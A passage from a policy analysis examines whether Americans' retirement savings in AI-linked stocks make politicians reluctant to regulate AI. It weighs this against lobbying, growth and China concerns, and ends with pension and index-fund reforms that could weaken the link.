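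An AI crash could lead to a new law if it exposed misconduct. Xinhua mentions reports in November 2026 that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining Nvidia's accounting, and Scherer accuses AI companies of using accounting tricks to hide their debts. But the law would probably deal with what companies tell investors, as Sarbanes-Oxley did. A crash caused by bad accounts would not by itself give Congress a reason to require safety tests for AI models.

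### OpenAI and the "backstop"

The argument over an AI bailout began before any crash. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* event that a federal "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance data centres. She was describing a loan guarantee, which would have lowered OpenAI's interest costs immediately and left taxpayers to repay its lenders if the company failed.

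After a public outcry, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that if one leading AI company failed, others would take its place.

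After his retreat, Altman still supported guarantees for building chip factories in the United States. In late October OpenAI had also asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. The credit would be worth $3.5 billion for a $10 billion data centre. Few people would call this a bailout in good times, but in a crash it would be one of the covert forms of bailout that Block describes.

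Within weeks Sacks wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession: "We can't afford to go backwards." The Open Markets Institute treats this as a sign that the industry expects to need a bailout. The statement works at least as well as an argument against regulation, even if no one asks for money. One half probably overstates AI's contribution, because imported chips count as investment but add nothing to American output.

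A few weeks after Friar's remark, Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argued in the essay *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains from seeming too big to fail even if no bailout ever comes. He reasoned that politicians who fear a crash will keep giving the industry favourable treatment on matters such as copyright and permits, and that investors will lend more readily if they think the government would step in.

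The second benefit can be large. Suppose lenders think an AI company has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, and that they would lose 60% of their money if it did. They need 3 percentage points of extra interest to cover the expected loss. If they believe, even without a government promise, that the government would repay them in half of such cases, they need only 1.5 points. On $100 billion of debt, this saves the company $1.5 billion a year.

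This is why Leicht thinks Friar's remark did damage. The belief was useful while it stayed vague. Once she mentioned a guarantee, the White House had to say no, and critics began to see even unrelated requests for support as attempts to get a bailout.

Leicht also doubts that a bailout would happen. He argues that governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, not their market value. The carmakers employed many people in Michigan, a politically important state, and in 1971 Congress guaranteed loans to Lockheed because the armed forces needed it. OpenAI employs relatively few people, mostly in California. A crash would also undermine OpenAI's claim to strategic importance, since people would ask why such an important technology had failed to earn the expected revenue.

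The exposure argument may answer the point about jobs, because shareholders live in every state even if OpenAI's employees don't. Leicht accepts part of this, calling a stock market crash "political poison for any incumbent". The point about strategic value depends on what caused the crash. If the technology had disappointed, the case for a rescue would be weaker. But if the technology was still improving and expensive borrowing or a price war had ruined the companies, officials who already restrict chip exports to China would still want American firms to lead.

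His second reason is that others could reuse much of what AI companies own. Many of the planned data centres haven't been built yet, and someone else could buy the finished ones cheaply, as happened with the fibre-optic cable that bankrupt telecom companies left behind. But AI chips lose value much faster than cable, so a buyer who waited several years for demand to recover would get a building full of outdated equipment. Even a quick sale would not protect savers from losses, because it would usually pay the lenders and leave little for shareholders.

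Leicht points out that AI companies are unpopular and that a bailout would be too. He expected the midterm elections to provide more evidence, and they did. Voters in ten states backed nearly every proposed restriction on data centres. This unpopularity is a strong reason to doubt that Congress would vote for an open rescue, but a much weaker reason to doubt support through tax credits or lower interest rates, which voters may not notice.

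### Refusing a bailout in advance

Opponents of a bailout want Congress to rule one out in advance. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recommends this in *Make Clear There Will Be No Bailout for AI Firms That Fail*. The Open Markets Institute report also tries to rebut each argument the companies might use. Scherer holds that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy, and that technology companies' failures would not spread as bank failures do. The last claim is by far the strongest. American export controls show that officials consider AI strategically important, even if Scherer disagrees with their reasons.

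On 29 October 2026 Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced House Resolution 1642 with 11 other Democrats. Casar (2026) opposes emergency loans, debt guarantees and capital injections for insolvent AI firms, or for financial firms that run into trouble because of AI, and says these firms should go through bankruptcy or the equivalent process for banks. The Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) lists what the sponsors want instead, including unemployment insurance, housing assistance and protection for people with pensions and retirement funds.

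The sponsors thus accept that savers would need help but oppose providing it by helping the companies. The American Federation of Teachers endorsed the resolution, although many teachers depend on pension funds that own AI-linked stocks. This suggests that people with retirement savings at stake will not automatically side with the firms.

The resolution calls for bankruptcies that give priority to pension and retirement fund holders, but it is less clear how this would work, because shareholders normally come last in a bankruptcy, behind every lender. A pension fund that had lent to a failed AI company might recover some of its money, but a 401(k) fund that owned the company's shares would usually get nothing unless Congress changed the order of payment. That change would make lenders charge more for future loans.

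The resolution covers only rescues of insolvent companies, so it would not stop the Fed from cutting rates or Congress from giving profitable technology companies a tax break. Those forms of support help shareholders most.

Its sponsors had a practical reason to act early. Manríquez (2026) explains in *‘Let Them Fail’* that the Fed needs only the Treasury secretary's approval for emergency lending, and that the Treasury can use a reserve called the Exchange Stabilization Fund with the president's consent. Neither step requires a vote in Congress like the one in September 2008. A 2010 law forbids emergency lending to save a single failing firm, but the Fed can still lend to a whole market. In March 2020 it announced that it would buy corporate bonds. The S&P 500 had fallen 34% in under five weeks and hit its low that day, well before the Fed bought any bonds.

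The resolution would not bind the Fed or the Treasury, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in January. Casar wants an early vote, and Waters is in line to chair the House Financial Services Committee, where she could propose binding limits. Some conservatives agree with them. Four days before the election, Bolt's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) urged Republicans to adopt the same position.

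However, refusing a bailout is easier before a crash than during one. American officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September 2008, then rescued the insurer AIG the next day.

Trump has talked about the government owning part of the industry. In June 2026 he named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which it might take stakes, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). One proposal was for OpenAI to donate shares to a public fund, though Stan (2026) notes in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that no legal mechanism for this existed. In July OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, and at the start of October Trump told *TIME* "I might" when asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, as Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

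None of this is a rescue. A company that gives away shares receives no money, and Trump raised the idea while AI share prices were still rising, so savers' losses can't have prompted it. A government stake could still make a later rescue more likely, because the government would have its own investment to protect. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) raises the related problem that the government would be regulating a company it partly owned. If OpenAI is valued at $850 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion. A rule that cut the company's value by 28% would cost the government about $12 billion, less than 0.2% of a year's federal spending, so the embarrassment of losing public money might matter more than the loss itself.

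The idea also has opponents on the right. Kyrylenko (2026) objects in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* that government stakes would concentrate even more power in Washington.

### How far an AI crash would resemble a bank run

Governments rescue banks because a bank owes its depositors fixed sums that they can withdraw at any time. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $90 billion of deposits can't repay everyone once its assets fall by more than 10%. If depositors suspect this has happened, they rush to withdraw their money before others do. The bank then has to sell assets quickly, which lowers the value of similar assets held by other banks.

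An index fund owes savers only the current value of its shares. If those shares fall by 30%, the account falls by 30%, but the fall can't bankrupt the fund. Savers may sell in a panic and push prices lower, but those who don't sell still own the same shares in the same companies. This is the main reason a government can let share prices fall without endangering the payments system.

The last two big American crashes support this. The S&P 500 lost about half its value after 2000, yet the economy shrank by less than 1% in the recession of 2001. It shrank by about 4% in the recession that began in late 2007, when the losses fell on banks with large debts. *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), by the economists Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor, reports a similar pattern in 17 countries since 1870, with stock market bubbles doing much more damage when lending had also grown rapidly.

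AI companies used to pay for most of their expansion out of profits. According to Casar, AI-related firms now hold trillions of dollars in debt, much of it from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or public bond markets. These investment funds get much of their money from insurers and pension funds. The investment funds publish little about their loans, so regulators may not know who would bear the losses in a crash.

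Suppose AI-related firms owe $2 trillion, they default on a quarter of it, and lenders lose 60% of the defaulted amount. The total loss is $300 billion, a twentieth of what households would lose from a 30% fall in the shares of the ten largest companies. The lenders' loss is still more likely to bring a rescue, because it would fall on institutions that have promised fixed payments to other people, and a few of them might be unable to make those payments. An insurer that had put too much into data-centre loans could struggle to pay its annuities, and banks that had lent to the credit funds would also lose money.

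Officials would then have good reason to save the lenders but little to save the AI companies' shareholders. The Fed could lend to insurers and credit funds and accept data-centre loans as security, while the companies that built the data centres went bankrupt. A retired teacher with an annuity would benefit from such a rescue even without owning any AI-linked stocks, but the near-retiree's shares in the bankrupt companies would still be worthless.

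## Telling the effect of savings apart from other pressures

The fourth link in the exposure argument is the hardest to test because a legislator who drops an AI bill for fear of savers' reaction may leave no record, whereas a rescue does. Weak federal regulation of AI is consistent with this link, but also with explanations unrelated to pensions. The useful evidence comes from cases where the savings explanation and the others would lead to different results.

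AI bills may stall simply because Congress passes few laws on anything. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Congress was just as slow to help AI companies. NOTUS, a political news site, reports that attempts to limit state AI laws failed twice in 2025 because members of both parties opposed them. In the second attempt, technology companies and the White House's AI adviser tried to use a must-pass defence bill (Bloomberg Government, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*, 2025). In June 2026 members were still circulating a draft that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Fear of upsetting savers could explain why restrictions stalled, but it doesn't explain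 why measures to help the companies stalled too.

### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies have good reason to fight rules that savers would barely notice. A rule that cost each of the ten largest companies $1 billion a year would take about $460 from the near-retiree. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an investigation by the government watchdog POGO, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent another $5.9 million, the most of any big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). At that rate the four companies would spend about $54 million a year, far less than they would gain if lobbying saved each of them $1 billion. Lobbying is therefore a better explanation than savings when a light rule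 fails.

Lobbying should also affect the details of a bill, as Hacker and Pierson argue. A company will fight a clause that exempts its rival, while a saver whose index fund owns both companies has little reason to care. And lobbyists can protect a developer that has no listed shares for savers to own.

Campaign money is a more public form of pressure. AI developers and leading figures in the industry gave over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts the super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

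The money supported both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June the groups in favour of safety rules had spent nearly $28 million and their opponents $22 million.

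Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money may have helped defeat Bores but didn't elect an opponent of regulation. In South Carolina's Senate race, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

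Leading the Future did better in the primaries. According to an article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates the group had backed had won, and two had yet to face voters. But a group that backs likely winners will have a good record even if its money has no effect. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

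Even so, legislators may fear becoming the next target of attack ads. The AI groups copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024. Congress later passed a law the cryptocurrency industry wanted. Fear of attack ads and fear of angering savers both depend on what legislators expect to happen, but they should appear at different times. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, so it can't explain why Congress had passed no AI safety law before then. If its money matters, members should have become more cautious about regulating AI after the launch, especially those facing a difficult primary.

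### Growth and competition with China

In November 2025, David Sacks warned that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession. His warning was about the whole economy, and Asianet Newsable reports that he was puzzled when people took it as support for a bailout. He returned to the subject in May 2026, two months after leaving his White House post. Fortune (2026) reports that he said, "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is", and credited AI with 75% of first-quarter growth.

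Politicians who believe this will protect data centre construction whoever owns the companies' shares, even in a country without 401(k)s. They would also oppose a limit on data centres more firmly than politicians who cared only about savers, because savers' losses on chipmakers might be partly offset by gains on the chipmakers' customers.

These explanations overlap, because rising share prices also encourage people to spend. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* estimates that AI investment and the extra spending from higher stock wealth together add more than a percentage point to growth. But an official who fears a recession will watch the market's total value, while one who fears losing savers' votes should care more about how many voters have lost a painful amount.

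Competition with China is the reason officials give most readily for limiting AI regulation. In January 2026 Sacks worried that a mass of state laws could make the country "lose the AI race". Fortune (2026) also quotes Trump's December 2025 order, which linked global dominance in AI to companies being "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

Export controls are better than safety rules for telling the effect of competition with China apart from that of retirement savings. The government restricted Nvidia's sales to China in April 2025 although its shares fell, which makes sense if officials put competition with China ahead of savers. It agreed to allow the sales again in July, days after Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion. Savers had recovered their losses by then, so the reversal was more likely due to lobbying by Nvidia or to trade talks with China.

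A treaty would be an even clearer test. If China agreed to an equally strict slowdown and inspectors could check that it complied, officials who fear losing the race would have much less reason to object. Slower growth at American AI companies would still hurt savers, so officials who fear a backlash from savers should object almost as strongly as before.

### Legislators' own shares and beliefs

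Many members of Congress have their own money in AI companies. *Congress Is Cashing In on the AI Boom* (Moore and Shaw, 2026) found that at least 106 members' households held AI investments worth between $82.8 million and $325 million in September 2026. Members report values only in broad ranges, so the average per household is somewhere between $780,000 and $3.1 million, at least eight times what the near-retiree has in the ten largest companies. If a lasting cut in growth lowered the value of these investments by 28%, the average household on the list would lose at least $220,000. An earlier version of the count, in *Here Are the Members of Congress Invested in the AI Industry* (Moore, 2026), included at least 44 members who sit on committees that deal with AI, chips or trade with China.

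If members of Congress are influenced by their own AI shares, those who hold them should oppose AI regulation more than colleagues without shares from the same party and equally wealthy districts. Their opposition should also weaken after they sell, even though their constituents' savings have not changed. A ban on owning shares would make many members sell, but the House bill that Fortune (2026) describes would lead to few sales, because it would forbid new purchases of individual stocks and let members keep what they have.

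The bill also leaves out the president. Trump held between $12.5 million and $58 million of Nvidia shares at the end of 2025, according to Kadoa's *Who in Washington owns and trades Nvidia stock*, though his company says independent managers run his accounts. He helped get Jensen Huang reinstated in November, which is as consistent with personal financial interest as with concern for savers but doesn't prove either motive.

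A politician who believes in light regulation can oppose AI rules without any financial pressure. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium in September and called on AI developers to regulate themselves. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) finds that Democrats generally want heavier rules than Republicans, but that both parties are divided. Someone who opposes regulation on principle should oppose it in every industry. The Trump administration has also loosened rules for coal, and because coal companies make up almost none of the S&P 500, fear of savers can't explain that decision. Belief in light regulation can explain the administration's policies on both coal and AI.

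### The reasons officials give

If savings make officials cautious, we would expect some officials to say so. Trump told voters that the Democrats' victory had shrunk their 401(k)s, but Sacks talked about growth and China, and Johnson talked about self-regulation. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California AI safety bill in 2024, he wrote that it could hold back innovation and that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in the state. He was worried about the industry and the jobs and taxes it brings, rather than the people who own its shares.

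Few officials would admit to protecting a donor or their own portfolio, but most politicians would be happy to say they were protecting people's retirement. Their silence about retirement savings therefore counts more against the exposure argument than silence about the other motives counts against lobbying or shareholdings as explanations. It isn't conclusive, since a politician might not want to remind voters how much they could lose.

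A researcher could also search hearings on AI, as suggested for past cases, and count mentions of China, jobs and innovation as well as retirement accounts. The exposure argument would gain support if mentions of retirement accounts became more common as AI companies' share of the index grew, and if members from districts with many shareholders made them most often.

### A test with votes in Congress

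The next step is to test whether members of Congress whose constituents own more stock vote against restraints on AI more often. The 2010 study by Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, which examined votes from 2008, is a good model. They found that campaign money affected votes on the bank rescue, and that members whose constituents had suffered a sharp rise in mortgage defaults were more likely to vote for help with foreclosures. The most conservative members responded less to both constituents and donors. The study thus compared the effects of constituents' interests, campaign money and ideology, which are among the pressures that matter for AI.

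Stock ownership is harder to measure than mortgage defaults. The Federal Reserve's survey of family finances is too small to give results for each congressional district. Tax data show how many people in each ZIP code report dividends, but people don't report dividends earned inside a 401(k), so the data miss the accounts that matter most. A researcher could use the survey to estimate holdings by age, income and education, then apply the estimates to each district's population. But the result would be a combination of those three traits, all of which affect votes for other reasons.

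Following the same members over time would remove some of this problem:

support for restraint = member's usual position + national mood at the time + b × (district's stock ownership × AI share of the index)

If the exposure argument is right, b is negative. Suppose 70% of families in one district own stocks and 40% in another, and AI companies grow from 25% to 40% of the index. The product of stock ownership and AI's share of the index rises by 10.5 percentage points in the first district and 6 in the second. If b were −1, support for restraint would fall by 4.5 points more for the first district's member than for the second's. The calculation compares members with their own past votes, so fixed differences such as party or a district's long-standing wealth would not distort it.

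Other changes in wealthy districts during the same years could still explain a shift in their members' votes on AI rules. Those districts may have gained AI jobs, attracted more money from AI donors or become more Democratic. The researcher would need to control for campaign money, local AI employment and members' own shares. The researcher could also run the same test on votes about industries that make up a tiny part of the index. If members from stock-owning districts turned against rules for those industries too, AI savings would not be the reason. Several states also redrew their districts before the 2026 election, so district figures for the new Congress need to be calculated using the new boundaries.

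The bigger obstacle is a lack of suitable votes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which leaves almost no differences between senators to explain. In September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One objection is usually enough to stop such a request, so a block reveals little about the other 99 senators.

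Votes on data centres show how easily a researcher could misjudge whether a vote favours the AI industry. On 30 September 2026 a bill to protect households from data centres' energy costs won 57 votes to 43 in the Senate, short of the 60 it needed. Democrats blocked it because they thought it too weak (CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a much larger bill that would make data-centre developers pay for their power and also speed up approval of energy projects. *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills* (Greenwood, 2026) lists Elizabeth Warren among the opponents, but she is a longstanding critic of big technology companies, so it would be a mistake to count her vote as support for the AI industry.

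The House passed that bill on 1 December, 249 to 176. Republicans supported it 202 to 11 and Democrats opposed it 165 to 46, according to Incumbent's vote-tracking page *H.R. 2347, as amended (Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026)* (2026). The official record, the House Clerk's *Roll Call 332* (2026), uses the bill's original title, the Survivor Justice Tax Prevention Act, so someone searching by title for votes on AI would not find it.

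Even a vote ideally suited to testing the effect might not reveal it. If the House divides evenly, support in the more exposed half of districts has to differ from support in the other half by about 9 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Suppose that owning stock makes people 5 points less likely to support restraint, as in the earlier estimate, and that 66% of adults own stock in the more exposed districts and 46% in the others. Public opinion in the two halves would then differ by only one point, and the gap in legislators' votes would have to be about nine times as large for the test to detect it. More roll calls would help, but not much if the same members always vote the same way.

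Lists of co-sponsors are another source of evidence. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI, and other members can co-sponsor these without waiting for party leaders to schedule a vote. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes one of them, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill for audits and transparency reports. However, co-sponsoring a bill carries little political risk when nobody expects it to pass, so a co-sponsor might still withdraw support before a real vote.

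An experiment could avoid most of these problems. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent some New Mexico legislators, chosen at random, the results of a poll of their own constituents on a tax rebate. Those legislators were more likely to vote as their constituents wanted. Shortly before a vote on an AI bill, researchers could similarly send half of a state's legislators an estimate of how much their constituents would lose if AI shares fell. If the estimate made no difference, either legislators already knew the figure or they didn't care. Researchers could ask a sample of them to guess the figure beforehand, which would help show which explanation was right.

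### Four jurisdictions in late 2026

If savings restrain governments, countries whose pensions hold few AI-linked stocks should regulate AI more strictly. The table compares four jurisdictions.

| | Savers' exposure | Rules for advanced AI | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | High, mainly through 401(k)s | A voluntary accord and no general safety law | Lobbying, growth, China, the president's beliefs |
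| California | High, and the state budget also depends on share prices | A binding law on disclosure and incident reports, with small fines | Democratic control, federal inaction |
| European Union | Low in France, Germany and Italy, higher in the Netherlands and Denmark | A binding law, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Few large AI companies of its own, a habit of regulating |
| South Korea | High for people who pick shares, low in most workplace pensions | A binding law, with very small fines | A wish to build up its own AI industry |

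The federal government and the EU fit the exposure argument. President Trump told foreign leaders in November that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. Since August the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, restrict their products and fine them. If it fined an American company, American savers would bear most of the cost.

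Differences within the EU fit the savings explanation much less well. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy pressed hardest for lighter treatment of the most general AI models, although their pensions depend little on financial markets. France and Germany had young AI companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, neither of which was publicly traded. Dutch and Danish pension funds are among the world's largest relative to the size of their countries' economies and own a lot of American stock, but the Dutch and Danish governments did not lead the resistance.

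American states don't fit the exposure argument well either. By that argument, California should be among the states most reluctant to regulate AI, because its budget depends heavily on income tax from share gains and stock-based pay, and its residents own many technology shares. Yet it passed its safety law before Congress had passed one. New York, the centre of American finance, followed with the law that Bores co-wrote. But both laws are light and threatened savers very little, and Newsom's veto of the stricter bill is compatible with the argument.

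Florida, where many retirees live, has both resisted and pursued AI regulation. An AI bill of rights supported by its Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, failed in 2026 (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). But Lau and colleagues report that the state has tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. That restraint would be much more severe than anything in California's law.

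South Koreans are heavily exposed to AI stocks, but through shares they own directly more than through workplace pensions. The memory-chip makers Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix made up about a third of the value of the country's main share index at the end of 2025, and around 14 million people, more than a quarter of the population, own shares directly. More than four-fifths of the money in workplace pensions is in products that guarantee savers won't lose what they paid in. The country's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to manage the models' risks, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

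Retirement savings probably don't explain such small fines, even though the exposure argument predicts this kind of caution. The law mainly applies to companies that develop or offer AI systems, while South Korean savers' money is mostly in companies that make chips. Higher fines would hardly affect chip sales, so savers had little reason to resist them. A tax on shares threatened investors much more directly, and the government dropped it in 2025.

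Four jurisdictions are too few to separate this many explanations. Even if their ranking by exposure were the exact reverse of their ranking by strictness, there would be a one in 24 chance of getting that order at random. The ranking by strictness is also unclear, since South Korea's law covers more than California's but has lower fines. The cases also influence one another. California legislated partly because Congress had not, and companies that already follow EU rules have less reason to fight similar ones at home. Comparing all 50 American states, or the positions the EU's 27 governments took while negotiating the AI Act, would give a researcher more cases with fewer differences between them.

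Changes within one country are more informative than differences between countries, because pension systems change slowly. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Joe Biden's order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Savers owned almost the same shares as they had the day before, so a change in their exposure can't have been the reason. In September 2026, when AI companies made up a larger part of the index, Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and then signed a safety accord with the companies in the same month. The accord was voluntary, but it moved policy slightly towards restraint when savers had more to lose.

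## What would weaken or strengthen the constraint

Someone who wants an AI rule to survive pressure from savers can write it so that share prices fall less, or change the pension system so that savers depend less on those prices. Meanwhile, stock-market listings and new savings policies are giving more Americans a stake in AI companies.

### Writing the rule

Starting a rule late prevents only a small part of the fall in share prices, because investors mark shares down for future costs as soon as they learn of them. In the earlier example, a cost of $1 billion a year that begins at once lowers an AI company's value by 0.5%. If the cost begins in year six, the value still falls by nearly 0.4%.

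A phase-in reduces investors' losses more when the rule slows growth. If profit grows at 15% a year until year five and at 10% for the next five years, the company loses 16% of its value, compared with 28% if the slower growth starts immediately. The near-retiree loses $15,200 instead of $27,400. But the losses are smaller only because AI companies keep growing quickly for longer, which may be what the rule was supposed to prevent. The delay would also give opponents at least two congressional elections to win a majority for repeal.

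Early notice spreads the same loss over a longer period. If investors think a bill has an 80% chance of passing, share prices reflect 80% of its effect before the vote. The near-retiree would lose about $21,900 of the $27,400 during the months of debate and $5,500 on the day the bill passed, so an opponent would find it harder to blame the whole loss on one vote. But early notice also gives opponents time to organise, and South Korea's retail investors needed less than seven weeks to defeat a tax proposal. Companies that knew a limit on data centres was coming would also hurry to build before it took effect.

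Investors demand a higher return when regulation is uncertain, and this can cost a company more than complying with the rule. A law can reduce the uncertainty by stating which companies it covers, what they must do and how large the fines can be. However, a fixed threshold for computing power or revenue can quickly go out of date, and companies can stay just below it. If regulators can revise the threshold, some of the uncertainty returns.

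The case for acting soon is that savers' exposure has been growing. According to Lee, the ten largest companies made up about 19% of the S&P 500 in 2015 and nearly 41% in 2025. If their share were still 19%, the near-retiree would have $45,800 in these companies and would lose $13,000 from the lasting cut in growth, less than half the present loss. If their share were 50%, the loss would be $34,200.

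But the exposure may also shrink without any policy. *In the Shadows of Giants*, from S&P Dow Jones Indices, reports that the ten largest companies' weight fell by 9 percentage points between 1965 and 1975, and by nearly 10 more in the following decade. In October 2026, AI stocks fell more than 13% while the rest of the index gained 8%, according to newsletter figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge Over Cap-Weight Since 2009* (2026). If AI stocks were 48% of the index at the start of that month, they were about 43% at the end. A government that waits for such a fall will know more about the risks of AI, but savers will have just lost money and may be less willing to lose more.

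### Changing the pension system

Lee's most thorough option for restructuring retirement finance is a larger Social Security programme or a guaranteed retirement income. Social Security collects payroll taxes and keeps its reserves in government bonds, so a fall in AI shares doesn't directly reduce its payments. An extra $100 a month would replace all the income the near-retiree would lose if shares in the ten largest companies fell by 30%. Paying it to about 54 million retired workers would cost roughly $65 billion a year. Congress already has to find money for the programme, because its main trust fund is likely to run out in the early 2030s.

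Higher retirement benefits would make a fall in share prices less frightening, but people with AI shares in their 401(k)s might still object to losing money. A guaranteed income paid from an investment fund would leave taxpayers to cover any shortfall, as public defined-benefit plans do now. The guarantee would reduce the country's dependence on AI shares only if it were funded by taxes or a different mix of investments.

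Lee also suggests that the Securities and Exchange Commission make index funds disclose concentration in terms savers understand. For example, a statement could show the near-retiree that $96,500 of a $670,000 account is in ten companies. This would be cheap, but it could strengthen the political constraint. In the experiments on share ownership, people's views seemed to change because they followed the market, which default savers currently do very little. Some would move their money, but most would probably leave it where it was and worry more about AI rules.

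For the same reason, giving workers better ways to leave the default fund, another of Lee's options, might not change much. Changing the default would have a larger effect. The 1974 law on workplace pensions requires employers to act in savers' best interests, and Lee proposes updating it so that they must also consider whether a default fund is too concentrated in one sector. Employers would then face legal risk either way, since workers could also sue over a more diversified default that fell behind the market.

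The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* calls for safeguards to keep pension funds and other large investors out of speculative securities linked to data centres. The proposal deals with debt more than with shares. It suggests forcing pension funds to sell securities whose collateral depends on data centres, placing stricter duties on the people who manage the money, or requiring them to report their exposure.

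This would do little about the near-retiree's shares in Nvidia or Microsoft, so it would do little to make regulation easier. It could do more to weaken the case for a bailout, which is strongest when losses fall on institutions that have promised people fixed payments. But if many funds were forced to sell data-centre loans at once, prices would fall and pensioners would bear the losses the policy was meant to prevent. Banning only new purchases would avoid this. Requiring holders to report these loans is the safest first step, because regulators don't yet know who holds many of them.

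### What an equal-weight or capped fund would do

Lee would also redesign indices so that no sector dominates the default, and offer equal-weight funds alongside the usual ones. An equal-weight S&P 500 fund puts about 0.2% of its money into each company and returns to those weights every quarter. S&P's 3% capped index is a milder alternative. If a company exceeds 3% of the index at a quarterly review, the index cuts its weight to 3% and divides the excess among the companies below the cap, in proportion to their size (Anguiano, *Introducing the S&P 500® 3% Capped Index*).

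The table applies each method to the near-retiree's $241,200 in US stocks. The capped fund's 25.2% comes from Morningstar's *iShares S&P 500 3% Capped ETF*, and its fee comes from iShares, which runs the fund. The other two fees are what large funds tracking the standard and equal-weight indices charge.

| | Standard S&P 500 | 3% cap | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the ten largest companies | 40% | 25.2% | 2% |
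| Near-retiree's money in them | $96,500 | $60,800 | $4,800 |
| Loss if they fell by 28% | $27,400 | $17,300 | $1,400 |
| Yearly fee | 0.03% ($70) | 0.09% after a discount ($220) | 0.20% ($480) |

The equal-weight column overstates the protection, because a rule that hurt the ten largest companies would probably hurt smaller chipmakers and software firms too. *Why 'equal weight' S&P 500 funds are having a moment* (Estrada, 2026) reports that technology companies made up about 17% of the equal-weight index and 38% of the standard one in August 2026. If every technology stock fell 28%, the near-retiree would lose about $11,600 in the equal-weight fund and $26,000 in the standard one.

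The cap seems to do even less to reduce the fund's exposure to technology as a whole. Trackinsight, a fund-data site, classed 37.5% of the capped fund as technology in September 2026. That figure is not strictly comparable with the 38%, which uses different categories, but much of the money taken from Nvidia and Microsoft clearly goes to other technology companies.

Fees are a small part of the cost. A fund's *tracking difference*, the gap between its return and its index's, includes its fee and trading costs. Pensions & Investments' *TOPC*, a factsheet named after the capped fund's ticker, reports a tracking difference of 0.11% in July 2026, or about $265 a year for the near-retiree.

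Missing gains can cost far more. The equal-weight index returned 13.9%, 13.0% and 11.4% in 2023, 2024 and 2025, by YCharts' figures, while the standard index returned about 26%, 25% and 18%. A saver who put $130,000 into the standard index at the end of 2022 had about $242,000 three years later, compared with $186,000 in the equal-weight index. The $56,000 difference is twice what the near-retiree would lose from a lasting cut in AI companies' growth.

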